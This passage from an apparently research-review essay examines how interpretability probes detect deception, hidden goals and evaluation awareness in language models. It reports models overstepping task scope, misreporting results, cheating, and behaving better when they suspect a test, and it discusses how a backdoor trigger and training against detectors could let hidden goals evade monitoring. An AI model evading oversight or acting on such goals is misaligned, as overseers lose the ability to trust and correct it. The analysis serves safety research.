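False leads also take up more of an investigator's time when a detector runs on everything a model does. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification on transcripts of AI agents at work. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but with a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the transcripts that contained falsification, and with one that flagged 1%, it caught only 18.9%. Suppose that one transcript in 1,000 contains falsification and that each honest transcript is a single turn, which understates the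 number of false alarms. In 100,000 transcripts, the stricter threshold would then catch 19 of the 100 that contain falsification and raise 999 false alarms, so about one alarm in 54 would be right. An investigator might accept that ratio if each alarm took a minute to check, but an alarm alone would not be grounds for accusing a model of falsification.

### Representing a goal and having one

Finding the concept of deception in an activation, or even a detailed description of a deceptive plan, doesn't show that the model has such a plan. A model can represent deception without deceiving anyone, as when it summarises a spy novel or helps a bank spot fraud.

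The probe in *AgentDecept* read activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed transcripts produced by a different model, Gemini. GLM hadn't falsified anything itself, so the probe must have detected something that a reader of the transcripts can notice. This is useful for monitoring, but it can't be evidence of GLM's own intentions.

Most deception probes read the activations of the model that writes the text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the best-known one in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A model receives the same factual statement twice, once with an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once to pretend to be a deceptive one, and a linear classifier is trained to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. Although the training data contained only simple facts, the probe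 had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations.

The probe transferred impressively from simple data to complicated behaviour. But it sometimes fired on completely honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. This is unsurprising, since the training examples were a kind of role-play.

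Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on a set of lies in which the model contradicts facts it knows because the prompt puts it under pressure. The AUROC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. When they replaced the generic instructions with ones about dishonesty under pressure, the AUROC rose to 0.697. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer explained 2.7%. This suggests that the probes detect different states depending on which kind of dishonesty the instructions describe.

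### When a lie and an honest answer are the same sentence

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although other tests show it knows. In Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies in this dataset were denials of knowledge. Checking whether a reply denies knowledge therefore detects the lies with an AUROC of 0.916, without looking at any activations.

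To remove this cue, they compared only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They tried directions built from role-play, which contrast the model's activations when it plays deceptive characters with those when it plays honest ones. In Llama's middle layer, these directions separated the lies from the honest replies no better than random directions might.

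A different direction did better. Al Zami and colleagues took 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, and wrote the same denials after all of them. Their direction was the difference between the average activations for the two sets. It separated the lies from identical honest denials in two of four models and narrowly in a third. The direction detects that the model knows the answer, which is enough to identify a lie when combined with the words of the denial, but it doesn't show why the model lied. A model that lies to keep a dangerous recipe from a stranger could look the same as one that lies to hide its abilities from its developers.

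Even for detecting lies, the results were poor at strict thresholds. When set to flag 1% of a dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors caught half the lies in any model.

### Too few certain cases

All these scores depend on labels that mark which responses are deceptive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. The dangerous kind is *strategic* deception, in which a system systematically tries to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. Applying that label requires knowing what the system believes and wants.

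Many supposed examples of strategic deception have a simpler explanation. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice seems closer to the opossum. Another model summarised loan applications and earned rewards for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. It learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It might have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or just have acquired a habit of harsh wording.

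A model that says something false may also be role-playing. Smith and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro to play a secret service agent questioned by the President about a breach. It lied, but it also described its ramrod posture and steady voice, as though it were writing a story. A prompt can also change what a model believes. When they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, they found it very hard to get it to say otherwise. If Gemini had come to believe the prompt, its claim to be Qwen was a mistake rather than a lie.

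Training a model organism to lie doesn't remove the difficulty, because researchers still have to check that it believes the opposite of what it says, which is harder when the model has been trained to conceal its belief. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are more trustworthy, but they cover only deception that the model spells out, so a probe that scores well on them may have learned to detect explicit talk of deceiving. Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody can currently tell whether deception probes work on strategic deception, not that they will fail.

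### Did a goal drive the action?

Changing a model's internal state can answer questions about motive that reading the state can't. Investigators usually want to know whether the model would have taken a particular past action without the goal. Joshi and colleagues call this a counterfactual question and distinguish it from questions about average effects. In their example, a model has complied with a harmful request, and the question is which change to its activation would have made it refuse. The answer holds for that run but may not extend to other prompts.

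Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which knowing what a state represented could have led investigators to infer the wrong motive. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491, along with a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. Its NLA explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where it misreported the tool's result, not earlier. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an answer, supported this conclusion. It traced the reply to a result that the model had worked out while reading the question and that outweighed the tool's result.

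The description "This state concerns deception" would have been reasonably accurate for the activation at that token, but it would have been a poor explanation of why the model wrote 491. The analysis shows where the number came from, but not why the model didn't mention the tool.

To count as a goal, a state must also do more than affect one action. Smith and colleagues point out that people explain behaviour by combining beliefs with desires, and that knowing any two of belief, desire and action helps predict the third. We can usually guess what an animal desires, such as food or safety, but a language model's beliefs and desires are both uncertain, so many combinations of them fit the same action.

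Varying the circumstances would narrow these down. Suppose investigators suspect that a model falsified a report to avoid being replaced. Suppressing the state they take to be the goal of avoiding replacement should stop the falsification. They should then leave the state alone and tell the model that an honest report is what would prevent its replacement. If the goal is real, the model should now report honestly. If it falsifies anyway, the state looks more like a habit of falsifying. In the formula for causal use, the explanation's prediction a(z, x) must be right across inputs x on which the same goal calls for different actions.

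No study described so far has passed a test like this for a production model's hidden goal, though such a test is already needed in practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns an evaluation in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

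Two months before the UK AI Security Institute reported the incident, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware that these actions were transgressive as it took them. Even if that is right, this awareness doesn't show whether the model was pursuing an aim of its own or was too eager to finish its assigned task, because it would be aware in both cases.

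### Concluding that no goal is present

A search that finds no hidden goal is reassuring only if it would have found one that was there. An explanation that omits something later layers need might omit the goal, which is why the search may require faithfulness to the downstream computation. A perfect score on the substitution test would show that, on the tested inputs, nothing the explanation omitted was needed.

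Present NLAs and transcoders fall well short of this. Completeness at one layer wouldn't be enough either, since the NLA for a later layer of the reward-model organism missed the organism's central goal. The labels also have to be correct, because a substitute can contain every number the model uses and still list the goal under a harmless name. Ruling out a goal therefore requires knowing what the listed parts do, so the explanation must also be faithful in the causal-use sense.

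An explanation can meet all these demands on the tested inputs and still fail on others. In the network with the trigger, an explanation that keeps only s preserves the output exactly on the tested inputs, s has the role the explanation describes, and the claim "the network gives the honest answer" passes every test. But the explanation fails as soon as an input contains the trigger and q differs from s.

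More tests of the same kind help only a little. If an explanation passes n independent random tests, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 tests, this bound is 3 in 10,000, which still allows up to 300 failures in a million uses. The bound also assumes that those uses resemble the tests, so it gives no assurance about a trigger that the test set never contains.

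A model might act as if it had a goal even though a complete and accurate list of its internal states includes none. Smith and colleagues discuss a chess program that chooses moves by searching through possible continuations. It may often play a discovered attack, in which moving one piece unmasks an attack by another, without having any internal feature for discovered attacks. They doubt that language models work in quite this way, but the example shows that a system can follow a regular pattern that no single state represents.

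Developers therefore use other arguments that a model has no hidden goal. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that unknown severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". It bases this on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, an analysis of how Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. For severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. The example with the trigger would lead us to expect this difference. A detector's failure to find a hidden goal is even weaker evidence if developers have trained the model against that detector, because the training may teach the model to evade detection without removing the goal.

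### Does the model know that it is being tested?

One possible trigger is the model's belief that it is not being tested. If r were 1 only when the model thought its situation was real, it would give the honest answer in every test it recognised. Investigators therefore need to know whether a model recognises their tests. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. A model's output may mention that it suspects a test, but the model may also suspect one without mentioning it, and nobody can observe what it believes.

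Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. In one of their evaluations, the model learns that an engineer is about to have it replaced and is having an affair, and researchers watch whether it blackmails the engineer. In one run, it declined without voicing any suspicion, but the NLA described the scene as "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

For each transcript, they took 50 random tokens from the model's responses and had another model judge the NLA's explanation of each. They counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 explanations indicated awareness of a test. Since they couldn't check this against the truth, they made three changes that ought to raise or lower the model's belief that it was in a test, and checked whether the measure followed:

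- They compared evaluations with real use. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion. In real coding sessions, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts.
- They steered the model towards or away from a direction for being tested, which they derived by comparing a prompt that announced a test with a matched prompt that didn't. On all six evaluations, measured awareness rose or fell as expected.
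- They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. A chemistry exam question, for instance, became a message from someone trying to identify a compound made in the lab. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were within the noise.

The 5% threshold is fairly rough. With 2 flags in 50 coding sessions, the true rate for such sessions could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Counting a transcript as aware if any one of its 50 tokens is flagged also magnifies errors, since a judge that wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000 would mark about 5% of transcripts as aware. The researchers say that the measure is good only for comparisons and that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. On the blackmail evaluation, the measure showed less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently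 because the 50 tokens mostly fell outside the short passage where the model expressed it.

Šekrst and Geld make a more basic objection. The three changes show that some state differs between tests and real use, but that state need not be a belief about being tested. A state that tracks how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would change in the same way.

The objection is strongest against the rewritten prompts, because making a prompt more realistic means making it less artificial. It is weaker against the steering, since the steering direction came from a statement that a test was under way. But steering may only have added the topic of testing to the activation, where the NLA then detected it. The two flagged coding sessions suggest that this can happen, because both were conversations about designing evaluations. The model represented evaluations in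 those sessions but, as far as anyone knows, did not believe it was being evaluated.

Researchers could separate these possibilities with inputs that look artificial but are real, such as exam questions that students paste in for help, and with tests that look natural. They could also keep the artificial setting and change only what they tell the model about it. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with an environment that tempts models to cheat. Adding a one-line statement that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The setting was equally artificial with and without the line, so artificiality can't explain the drop. The result is tentative and comes from a single environment, and the line may have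 worked as a hint to behave well. The result also doesn't show what the model believed without the line.

### Internal evidence in recent system cards

Developers now report internal evidence of this kind when they release a model, and their claims involve different senses of faithfulness. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, which is a claim about the information they contain. It also made a causal claim, that evaluation awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

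The November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 combines the two in one score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes its method. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge then rates the model's evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

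This is worded as a measure of causal use, but it relies on a judge's interpretation of a transcript to connect a reading to a choice. Showing causal use requires changing the state and finding that the choice changes too. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. The 43% could include transcripts in which the model behaved better because it suspected a test, which would undermine the audit, and others in which the suspicion changed only some harmless detail. Comparing the model's behaviour with and without steering against awareness would help distinguish these cases, provided the steering doesn't affect that behaviour in other ways.
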